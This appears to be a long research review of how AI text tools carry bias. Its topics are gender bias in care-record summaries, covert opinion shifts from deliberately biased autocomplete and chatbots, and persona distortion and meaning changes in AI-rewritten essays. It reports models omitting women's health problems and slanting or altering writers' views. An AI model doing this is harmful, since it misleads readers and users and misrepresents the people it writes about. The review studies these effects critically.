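Rickman left the models' random variation at its default setting, so two summaries of the same record would also have differed. The differences within any single pair may therefore be due to chance. The evidence for a gender difference comes from the totals, because small chance differences matter less when the same pattern recurs across hundreds of records.

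Like the test in the purchase experiment, the significance test for health terms makes the result look more certain than it is, because six summaries of one record will often repeat the same diagnosis. But Gemma showed the same pattern when Rickman repeated the exercise with about 400 invented care notes, and Llama 3 again showed no significant differences. Gemma's results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

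*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models prioritise emergency patients, improves on this design in two ways. It measures how much a model's output varies when nothing in the case has changed, which gives a baseline for judging the effect of gender. It also changes names and genders separately, because a name may affect the output by suggesting race or age. With care records, summarising each man's note twice would show whether the summaries for men and women differ more than two summaries of the same man's note.

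### Two plausible summaries of one person

In one pair of summaries, the subject is 84 and lives alone. Gemma wrote that the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", and that the woman, despite her limitations, was "independent and able to maintain her personal care".

Each summary looks neutral when read alone. The man's lists relevant facts in ordinary professional language. The woman's seems balanced because it describes her limitations and then how she copes. Neither contains praise, blame or an obviously loaded word. If both are accurate, they describe someone who has poor mobility but still manages to wash and dress, and the difference is in which of those facts is presented as most important for a social worker to know.

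As with search summaries, checking each statement against its source might not expose this choice. Rickman searched all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses. The gender differences in Gemma's summaries therefore came mainly from leaving out women's problems. For example, where a man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, the woman's had only "health complications".

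A social worker would normally see only the summary of the actual record, not the one the AI would write if the person's gender were changed. Reading more summaries would not solve the problem, because even if she noticed that the men on her list sound sicker than the women, they may really be sicker. Changing only the gender in a record rules out that explanation, so the method can reveal a judgment that no individual reader would see.

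The comparison cannot show which summary is better. Gemma may understate women's needs, overstate men's, or both. Rickman favours the first interpretation, and the low number of invented diagnoses supports it, but every summary leaves something out. Specialists who read the original record could judge which version kept its emphasis. The method is also of little use where a person's sex is relevant to their care, since Rickman had to exclude those cases.

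### From wording to services

Rickman measured Gemma's wording but inferred its effect on care. For the wording to affect someone's care, a social worker or manager would have to form a different impression of the person, that impression would have to change the assessment of need or its urgency, and the assessment would have to change the services offered.

The inference is reasonable, because care managers use records to decide how quickly to act and councils allocate care according to need. Joung, Nam and colleagues similarly say in *Making Visible, Making Invisible* that social work records determine eligibility and influence whose needs an authority recognises. Framing experiments also show that much smaller changes in wording can alter how people judge someone. But a social worker has more information than the participants in those experiments had, including the original notes and usually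 a meeting with the person. Rickman accepts that an in-person assessment should correct some first impressions, but thinks it optimistic to expect it to correct all of them.

Researchers could test whether the wording of summaries affects care decisions by giving social workers summaries in Gemma's blunter and vaguer styles, then comparing how urgently they would act and how many hours of care they would recommend. If half the summaries in each style were about a man and half about a woman, the experiment would also show whether social workers have gender biases of their own, which might add to the model's or partly cancel them.

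### AI summaries in English social care

According to LSE, more than half of England's local authorities were using language models to support social workers by August 2025, but it was unclear which models, so Rickman's results don't show that any particular council's software has this problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care, according to the British Christian charity CARE (2026). Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* reports that about a third of social workers use such tools.

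Many of these tools do a somewhat different job from the one Rickman tested. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, describe systems that record an assessment meeting, transcribe it and summarise it into a standard template. A template with headings for mobility and mental health might make a model cover the same subjects for everyone, but the model could still write that a man is "unable" to do a task and that a woman "requires assistance" with it. A long conversation also contains more to leave out than a 500-word note, though Rickman sees no compelling reason why length alone would change how models write about gender.

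AI can also reveal clients' needs. Joung and colleagues gave four social workers in South Korea an AI note-taking tool for two weeks, and the social workers reported that it captured information they had missed when interviewing older clients. A fair comparison would therefore measure AI summaries against the records that social workers write without help, which also have omissions and possibly gender biases.

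The usual safeguard is for a social worker to check the output. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Parker (2026) warns of serious consequences if this review is poor. Review should work best against invented statements, because the social worker was at the meeting and can recognise them. It is weaker against selective emphasis, because the social worker could accept either description of the 84-year-old.

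Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* describes a report in which the institute called councils' current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Social Work Today reports that the institute considered the summarising feature a particular source of possible bias and cited a study of English long-term care records, apparently Rickman's.

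The British government has since encouraged wider use. Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) lists summarising case notes among the benefits of AI and describes a pilot in Swindon, where an AI tool cut the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30 and the write-up from four hours to one and a half. The announcement gives no figures on whether the tool treated different groups alike. Shorter conversations could leave less time to discover what a record has missed, which would weaken the correction that Rickman hoped an assessment in person would provide. But they may be shorter simply because social workers no longer stop to take notes.

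Rickman recommends that regulators who want fair systems require councils to measure bias. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) states that the new guidance is non-statutory, so it does not create such a duty.

### Other models and other traits

Rickman's repeat with invented notes used the same models, so it does not show whether newer ones behave like Gemma. The versions tested were small even for 2024, with 7 billion parameters for Gemma and 8 billion for Llama 3, and are far behind today's leading models. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) did not test summaries, but it suggests that newer models still vary. On its measure of inclusivity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a significant gap between its female and male scores, while Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4.1 Fast did not.

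Résumé summaries showed a different pattern. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) changed the apparent gender or race of job applicants and compared the summaries using automated measures. Changing gender made almost no difference for any model, but changing race made some difference for all but one. For Mixtral 8x7B, about 17 percent of the statistical tests for race were significant. A model that treats men and women alike may therefore still treat racial groups differently, and a result from care records may not apply to hiring.

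Whether a test finds a difference can also depend on what it measures. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote about 100 encounters with HIV patients, with only race or ethnicity changed. The researchers compared sentiment, subjectivity and reading ease. Those measures could easily miss a change from three named illnesses to "health complications", which is just as calm and easier to read.

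Other researchers have tested models' recommendations instead of their wording. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a study in which researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient profiles. The models sometimes changed a patient's priority, tests or treatment even though the clinical details were identical. This is closer to allocational harm, but the models made these decisions themselves, so the study cannot show how a social worker would respond to a slanted summary. Testing only decisions would also miss some bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model can reach the same answer for two patients but add stereotyped assumptions about one of them to its explanation.

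## Autocomplete that leans to one side

Autocomplete appears while somebody is still working out what to say, whereas a summary or search result reaches its reader as finished text. When the writer pauses, the software suggests the next words, and the writer can accept them, change them or keep typing. If most of the suggestions favour one side of an issue, they could change both the text and the writer's opinion.

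### Three experiments with biased suggestions

The basic design comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant with hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Later, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions about as far the other way (d = 0.19).

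Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because stating a view beforehand might have committed people to that view. The assistant affected these answers too, by 14 percent of a standard deviation, so they don't reliably show what people originally believed.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, extended the design to public policy in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the 1,485 participants in the first experiment wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second group received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set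 to favour testing. A third wrote without autocomplete after reading a fixed list of the AI's arguments. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), people who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. This is about twice the effect of reading GPT-4o's deliberately liberal histories, but the history readers were asked broader questions, while these writers were asked about the issue they had just written about.

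The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions weeks before the writing task, which fixed the problem of unreliable starting points. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the Constitution prohibits cruel punishment. The opinions of people who saw suggestions again moved towards the AI's position, while those of people who wrote alone did not change.

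### Whether writers noticed

About three-quarters of the assistant's users called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, only 10 percent of writers who agreed with the opinion in the suggestions, and 30 percent of those who didn't, said the suggestions were unbalanced.

These figures probably overstate how many people thought the assistant was neutral, because the question covered both whether its suggestions were reasonable and whether they were balanced. A writer can find a suggestion reasonable and still see that it supports one side. Still, anyone who had noticed a consistent lean would have had good reason to disagree with "balanced", and few people disagreed.

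A lean may also be harder to notice in autocomplete than in a summary. Autocomplete continues what the writer has begun, so a suggestion that favors one side can look like help in finishing the writer's own point. The writer also sees only a few suggestions, one at a time, and not the arguments the software could have offered for the other side.

### Reading the same arguments as fixed text

In the first experiment, autocomplete changed opinions more than the fixed list of arguments did, so the arguments alone could not explain the shift.

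In the abstract of their preprint, Williams-Ceci and colleagues concluded that the influence was partly due to people putting biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the published abstract, available in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, they conclude only that the suggestions did not work solely by bringing the AI's arguments more readily to mind.

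The cautious version is better supported because the two conditions differed in several ways. People read the list once, before they began writing, while suggestions kept appearing and fitted the sentence in progress. The list was also easier to skim or forget. To isolate the effect of having the suggestions in one's own text, a study could show them beside the essay at the same moments, with no way to insert them.

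About 30 percent of the autocomplete users in the first experiment accepted no suggested words, yet their opinions also shifted. These users chose to ignore the suggestions, a choice the control group never had, so the two groups may have differed from the start. However, Jakesch and colleagues found that writers who disagree with a model accept less of its text. If that was also true here, the people who accepted nothing probably began further from the AI's position than average, which makes their shift more surprising.

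### Warnings before and after writing

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they started writing and told others immediately after they finished. Neither measure reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warning to help, because most people in the first experiment had not recognised the bias and similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

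Science News compares the warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, while Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes it as a warning about misinformation. But Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in a statement quoted in that article that they told people the AI "is going to be (or was) biased". The difference matters because a notice about mistakes encourages people to check facts, which would not expose a one-sided selection of true arguments.

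The experiment was probably too small to detect a warning that helped only a little. Each group would have had about 275 people if the researchers divided the 1,097 participants evenly among four conditions: writing alone, using the assistant with no notice, using it after a warning and using it before a debriefing. If changes in opinion had a standard deviation of one point, a warning would have had to reduce the shift by about 0.17 points, or more than a third, to be distinguishable from chance. Williams-Ceci told Dolan both that the measures made no "dent" in the shift and that they "didn't reliably reduce" it, and the second description fits the evidence better.

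A direct warning did not remove most of the effect, perhaps because it gave people nothing specific to do. A writer who knows that a tool is biased doesn't necessarily know which arguments it leaves out, or how far to adjust an opinion to compensate. The debriefing came even later, after participants had written an essay on the issue. When Jakesch and colleagues debriefed their participants in 2023, they linked to a nonpartisan list of pros and cons, which might work better than just announcing the bias because it supplies the missing arguments.

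Warnings of political bias do seem to make ChatGPT less persuasive in conversation, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). This may be because people recognize an argument more easily in a conversation than in autocomplete suggestions. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning about autocomplete must appear beside each biased suggestion to have any effect.

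### Writing by reacting to suggestions

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when suggestions appear. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then immediately played back each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking at particular moments.

Writers normally start with an idea from memory and then look for words to express it. Here, suggestions appeared after a second or two of inactivity, often while people were still thinking. One participant said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People asked themselves whether they agreed with what was on the screen instead of what they thought about social media. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

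People can agree with a suggestion they would not have written themselves. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because "they weren't wrong". Others accepted sentences because they were well written, and two eventually began pressing tab to accept suggestions before they had finished reading them.

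Writers often changed accepted text to sound more like themselves, or added an example from their own lives, but usually kept the underlying point. Even rejecting a suggestion could change an essay's direction. One participant who disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media began arguing against its points, so the assistant still influenced which points came up. But writers felt in control because they could always edit or delete the text. One denied being influenced, on the grounds that they had turned down some of the suggestions.

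People in interviews like these may invent plausible reasons for choices they barely thought about, so Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. On average, writers with an assistant accepted about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent faster. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. In a simulation based on the pauses of people who wrote alone, suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds, so the assistant's users apparently spent much of the time they saved on reading suggestions.

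The time saving is uncertain. Bhat and colleagues discarded incomplete logs and sessions with unusual writing or pause times, which removed about 9 percent of the sessions without an assistant and 17 percent of those with one. Such uneven exclusions could create or hide a difference of 20 seconds.

The assistant's effect on subject matter is clearer. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about keeping in touch and connecting with people around the world. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic also had about four times the odds of the topic appearing in their essay, and 1.65 times the odds of saying something about it in their own words. These two figures do not show how much the suggestions caused, because somebody who has started a sentence about addiction is likely to get a suggestion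 about addiction. The comparison between the two assistants avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to them.

### Why opinions change

Suppose a Harwick resident starts a letter to the council with "The Mill Lane pool" and pauses to remember when her children learned to swim there. The AI assistant suggests "has become an expense the town can no longer justify". She rejects the suggestion, but her letter still turns to the cost, and her next sentence is about whether £400,000 is really so much money.

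One explanation is that the suggestions interrupted her thinking before she reached her own ideas. If she had kept thinking, she might have written about swimming lessons, and those would have been on her mind when someone later asked for her opinion. This fits the interviews and the shift among people who accepted none of the suggested text. It also fits the weaker effect of the fixed list, because people finished reading it before they started writing and could then think without interruption.

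Another explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing. Williams-Ceci described several versions of this to Dolan. People may adjust their opinion to match their essay because the mismatch causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. They may infer what they believe from what they wrote, as self-perception theory holds. Or the arguments they wrote about may come to mind more easily.

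There is good evidence that writing can change opinions even without AI. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories had 4,898 people write either an essay against their own view or a neutral one. The two groups ended up with different attitudes. But among those who argued against their own view, having a high or low degree of choice about writing the essay made no significant difference. Dissonance theory predicts a larger change when people feel they chose freely, so the result supports self-persuasion but casts doubt on dissonance as the cause. The participants also knew they were arguing against their own view, whereas people using autocomplete thought the view they were expressing was their own.

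People may also mistake the AI's ideas for their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, participants tried to remember where each idea and sentence had come from. When the AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95 percent lower than when the participant had done both. Writers do something similar when they elaborate on an AI's suggestion.

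But confusion about sources cannot easily explain an opinion shift that appears minutes after writing, when memories are fresh. People can also make the opposite error and credit the AI with their own ideas. Confusion seems more likely to matter later, by making an argument hard to discount even if people learn that the tool was biased.

Crowding out and self-persuasion probably work together, since suggestions affect which arguments a writer considers, and writing about those arguments can make them more convincing. Researchers could separate the two by having some people list their own arguments before switching on the assistant. If the shift were smaller in that group, crowding out would be an important cause. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

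Software designers could also make suggestions less intrusive. Bhat and colleagues propose showing suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear, and putting those that introduce new ideas in a sidebar. Offering several alternatives might also make it clearer that the writer has a choice. The researchers did not test these changes.

### Biased on purpose, measured once

The researchers prompted the assistants to favor one side, and the resulting bias was strong. In the 2023 experiment, independent raters judged that 86 percent of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. A commercial tool with a latent bias would probably be less consistent. Models can shift the stance of a finished text without being told to, but these experiments do not show whether unprompted autocomplete leans enough to change anyone's mind.

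In the 2026 experiments, the control groups had no assistant, so some of the difference could come from using any autocomplete. The 2023 experiment gives better evidence that the lean itself matters, because assistants with opposite leans moved opinions on the same question in opposite directions. A group with balanced suggestions would have helped in both studies.

Participants were also in paid online studies that required them to write about a set issue, and they gave their opinions soon afterwards. It is unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or would grow with repeated use. Research on chatbots offers some indirect evidence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that covertly favoured it. Their opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10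 remained three weeks later.

In their main experiment, with 3,160 people, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip in arguments against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the shift did not clearly grow from week to week. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 0.49 points, about as much as biased autocomplete did in the essay experiments.

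The covert arguments had so little effect partly because basic income rarely came up, and 40 percent of the users assigned to the biased chatbot never saw it mentioned. Someone writing an opinion piece with autocomplete has already raised the subject, so a biased assistant could offer a slanted suggestion at every pause. Naaman points out that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. Whether autocomplete could change that many depends heavily on how often people use it to write about politics, which the essay experiments could not measure because they assigned the topics.

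## Political opinions and essays rewritten by AI

People ask language models to write whole paragraphs for them or to improve ones they have already written. Readers form an impression of the author as well as the subject, so the framing can make someone seem more opinionated, better educated or less angry than their own words would. *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) calls a systematic difference of this kind persona distortion and tests for it in five preregistered studies of political writing in the United Kingdom.

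### The same writers with and without AI

In the main study, 1,501 people each gave their opinions on three propositions drawn at random from a list of 100. One proposition was that the UK should make Covid-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT) then wrote its own paragraph based on the participant's rating, bullet points or paragraph. Participants edited the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion.

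Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes without knowing that AI was involved. Röttger and colleagues left out the 16 percent of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph to the AI's version, since those writers presumably would not have used it.

Readers' impressions changed on all 29 attributes. On scales from 0 to 100, writers who had used AI seemed a little over 4 points more extreme in their opinions, but also more hopeful and more than 3 points less angry. They seemed more than 7 points more confident, and their paragraphs seemed about 9 points clearer and 23 points more informative.

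With 2.9 million ratings, even trivial effects can be statistically significant. Perceived fear, for instance, fell by less than one point. The effect on confidence is larger. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so Cohen's d is roughly a third.

Readers also guessed the writers' backgrounds, and AI made the writers seem more educated (odds ratio 5.3) and higher-earning (4.4). For example, if readers of the unassisted paragraphs thought 30 percent of the writers had a degree, an odds ratio of 5.3 would raise that to about 69 percent. AI also made writers much more likely to seem like native English speakers, and slightly more likely to seem white.

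The amount of distortion depended on what the model received. Across the 20 attributes that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was about 10 points when the model had only the writer's agreement rating or the bullet points. With the whole paragraph, the change was about 6 points when the instruction was to "improve" it and a little under 5 when it was to "rewrite" it. Some distortion is inevitable when the model receives only a rating, such as 70 out of 100, because it has to make up the reasons. But the model still changed how the writer came across when it had the full paragraph, which included the writer's reasons and hesitations.

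The three models distorted impressions by almost the same amount on average, so the effect probably does not come from one company's design choices. All three date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

Röttger and colleagues found that AI made readers' impressions of writers less accurate. They compared those impressions with the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves. AI could have made the impressions more accurate, since a person with firm views may write hesitantly without help.

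AI-assisted writers also seemed more alike. Ratings varied less on 22 of the 29 attributes, including confidence, so a reader would find it harder to tell who was certain and who had doubts.

### Why writers accepted the AI's version

Writers edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs, and usually changed little. In 63 percent of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to the one they had already written, so they were not choosing it to save effort. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

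The participants had little at stake because they were writing about assigned topics for strangers. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might check the text more carefully if their job or reputation depended on it.

Writers also rated how acceptable they would find various changes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Appearing clearer scored 81, while appearing more politically extreme scored 35. Writers generally found the largest distortions most acceptable. Someone who accepted the AI's paragraph therefore got a big improvement in apparent quality along with smaller changes that many writers say they don't want.

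A second study tested whether writers accept the unwelcome changes because they don't know about them. In it, 669 new writers did the same task, but most had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. One warning described changes that writers tend to dislike, such as seeming more extreme. Another described changes they tend to like, such as seeming clearer, and a third described both. None of the warnings had a reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred the AI's version.

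Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably does not explain the preference. But the warnings only told writers what AI tends to do. A writer could believe the warning and still see nothing extreme in the rewritten paragraph, because noticing the change requires guessing how a stranger would read each version. A stronger test would show writers how readers had actually rated both versions. With roughly 500 choices in each group, the study would also probably have missed a change in preference of less than six percentage points.

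Warnings about biased autocomplete also failed to reduce its influence, but unlike the warnings discussed here, they were about the writer's own opinion rather than how the writer would appear to others.

### Choosing the least distorting draft

Developers could try to reduce the distortion in the model's output if writers don't correct it. In the third study, Röttger and colleagues tested two ways of making writers seem less extreme. Each of 769 writers used an ordinary model for one proposition and a modified model for each of the other two, and 2,543 readers rated the results. The models received only bullet points because that input had produced the strongest extremity effect. This explains why the effect was 7.4 points without intervention, compared with a little over 4 in the main study.

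The simpler method added a 113-word instruction saying that AI makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model should preserve the writer's stance. Most of the effect remained. It fell to 6.2 points, a reduction that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The model did not have the writer's own paragraph, which would have shown how strongly the writer would put the argument.

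The second method, reranking, produced several drafts and chose among them with the help of two reward models, which are AI systems trained to score text. Röttger and colleagues trained them on the ratings from the main study. One predicted where readers would place a draft on a scale from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (in favour). The other predicted from the bullet points where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. Extremity is the distance from the midpoint, 50, so the software calculated for each draft

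δ = |draft's predicted stance − 50| − |own paragraph's predicted stance − 50|

A positive δ means that the draft would make the writer seem more extreme, and a negative δ means more moderate. The software multiplied positive values by 0.688 and negative values by 0.448, then chose the draft whose result had the smallest absolute value. The weights are based on the proportion of writers who objected to each kind of change.

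Suppose a Harwick resident writes bullet points in favour of closing the Mill Lane pool, and the reward model predicts that readers would place her own paragraph at 65, or 15 points from the middle. The AI produces three drafts:

| Draft's predicted stance | δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | 17 | 11.7 |
| 69 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 60 | −5 | 2.2 |

The software would pick the draft at 60. The draft at 69 is closer to her own position, but it overshoots, and more writers object to a draft that overshoots their position than to one that falls short.

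The formula would give a draft at 35 no penalty, even though the draft would oppose the closure, because 35 is also 15 points from the middle. This flaw would rarely matter, since a model given her reasons for closing the pool is unlikely to argue for keeping it open.

Reranking reduced the extremity effect from 7.4 points to 3.4, a cut of 54.6 percent before rounding. The reward models had an average error of about 9 points when predicting the stance of a writer's own paragraph, so reranking can reduce the distortion on average and still choose the wrong draft for a particular person.

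Writers also liked the reranked paragraphs less, preferring them to their own in 48.8 percent of cases, compared with 58.9 percent without an intervention. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to side effects on qualities that writers value. Reranking reduced the AI's boost to perceived confidence and clarity by about 27 percent each, and to perceived knowledge by about 17 percent. Writers who seem to hold a stronger position also tend to seem more confident and clearer to readers. The more closely readers' ratings of a quality correlated with their ratings of extremity, the more reranking reduced the AI's effect on that quality.

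This explanation is plausible, but the way the drafts were produced may also have contributed. The ordinary model wrote one paragraph, while the reranking system prompted for several alternatives, which could have been worse on average for reasons unrelated to stance. Giving some writers a randomly chosen alternative would have separated the two explanations. If the trade-off is real, a company that wants people to like its writing assistant has a commercial reason not to correct the distortion.

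### Trust and persuasion

The last two studies tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. In the fourth, 802 people played a trust game. Each reader had 20 pence per round and decided how much to give the author of a paragraph. The author would supposedly receive three times that amount and choose how much to send back, but there was no live author, and the researchers paid everyone a fixed return. Readers gave 1.56 pence more when AI had written the paragraph than when a person had written it alone.

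In the fifth study, 7,996 people gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than unassisted ones did.

Both studies used pairs of paragraphs from the main study, half with the most distortion and half with the least. In the low-distortion pairs, AI increased the amount given by 0.58 pence and had no significant effect on persuasion. In the high-distortion pairs, it increased the amount by 2.49 pence and persuasion by 2.87 points. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the effects come from distortion by AI rather than from AI assistance in general.

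That is hard to conclude from this design, because they selected the pairs and did not vary distortion at random. Their distortion score averages the changes in all 20 scale ratings, including clarity and informativeness, so a pair could score high because the person wrote a poor paragraph and the AI a good one. People may trust better writing more and learn more from it, and the extra extremity or confidence may have no effect. Researchers could test this by comparing AI versions of the same paragraph that are equally clear but differ in how confident they sound.

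The readers also didn't know that the writers had used AI. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with 261 people, disclosing AI's involvement generally made authors seem less trustworthy and less competent. The advantage in the trust game might therefore shrink or disappear if readers knew about the AI use.

### Essays that took no side

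Other research seems to show the opposite of the extremity effect. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use as much or as little as they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or remaining neutral.

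Essays by people who used the AI heavily were 68.9 percent more likely to be neutral than essays by people without access to it. This is a relative increase, so if 40 percent of the essays written without AI had been neutral, about 68 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been neutral.

The experiment randomly assigned access to AI, but participants chose how much to use it. Of the 55 with access, 27 were heavy users and 28 used it for less than 40 percent of their text, including 12 who refused to generate any text with it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people with access to the 45 without it would avoid this problem, but it would measure the effect of access rather than heavy use.

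Abdulhai and colleagues write that the heavy users' essays did not convey their actual opinions. But the questionnaire before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, not participants' views on whether money leads to happiness. The study therefore can't show that anyone's essay differed from what they believed.

Some of the published conversations suggest how the neutral essays came about. One heavy user asked for ideas and got a list of ten angles, including basic needs, the limits of wealth and cultural differences. The user then requested an introduction arguing that people need money for necessities but that money alone can't bring true happiness. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the finished essay as "a neutral balanced take". The user had asked for that position, though possibly after getting the idea from the model's list. Another user requested one paragraph from an objective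 point of view and another from a subjective one, which also made a balanced essay likely.

The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. Like the British writers who preferred the AI's paragraphs, the heavy users seem to have accepted text that represented them less well in some ways because they liked it overall.

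### Revisions of older essays

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied how models edit finished drafts. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft and the student had revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

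They used embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The students' revisions changed the embeddings slightly and in many directions. The models' revisions usually changed them much more, and mostly in the same direction. The models also replaced many more of the original words than the students did.

Changes in style or vocabulary also alter an embedding, so it does not measure stance. The evidence that the models changed the students' conclusions comes from individual examples. One student wrote that the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to revise the essay for grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America was not ready. It dropped the word "perhaps" and reversed the student's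 reason, so the argument barely makes sense. The error is serious, but a few examples cannot show how often it happens.

Abdulhai and colleagues stress that models changed the meaning even when told to make minimal edits or to correct only the grammar. But their "minimal" instruction was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites large changes. The grammar instruction was a fairer test. On one measure, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5-mini moved the text about three times as far when the models were also given the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence, among other things. Without those comments, the shifts were small. Some of the apparent failure to limit edits may therefore come from conflicting instructions.

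The models also removed much of the first person. When asked for a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and often replaced personal experiences with general statements. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models similarly made the narration more abstract and retrospective when they rewrote personal stories. Instructions to preserve the writer's voice reduced some of these changes more than others.

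The revisions contained more negative and more positive emotional words, whereas Röttger's readers saw less anger in AI-assisted paragraphs. These findings are compatible because words such as "fatal" and "risk" can count as negative even in a sentence that does not sound angry.

### More extreme or more neutral

The British paragraphs and the American essays differed in several ways that could explain why AI made one group seem more extreme and the other more neutral:

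| | Political paragraphs | Essays on money and happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Explain an opinion on a specific policy | Answer a broad question |
| What the model received | The writer's rating, reasons or full paragraph | Whatever the user typed, sometimes just a request for ideas |
| Comparison | Two texts by the same person | Essays by different people |
| Measure | Ratings by human readers | A yes, no or neutral label from GPT-4o |

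The most important difference is probably the input. In the political study, the input usually included the writer's position, and the model had to argue for it. Given a rating of 70 in favour of closing the Mill Lane pool and two reasons, the model would probably write a competent case for closure. The task would not require it to mention the doubts that kept the resident from choosing 100. If asked only whether the pool should close, the same model might list arguments for both sides, and a resident without a firm view might submit that list.

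The task also matters because the question about happiness invites a qualified answer, such as "money helps up to a point," whereas people can simply be for or against compulsory vaccination. Even one of the essays written without AI argued that money leads to happiness only when it meets real needs. GPT-4o could classify such an essay as neutral or as a qualified yes, depending on how it interprets the categories.

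The measures also differ. A writer's move from mild to strong support could show up in the readers' ratings, but the three labels would put both versions in the same category. Average extremity can also increase while some people become more neutral. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and both are consistent with models failing to match the strength of a writer's opinion.

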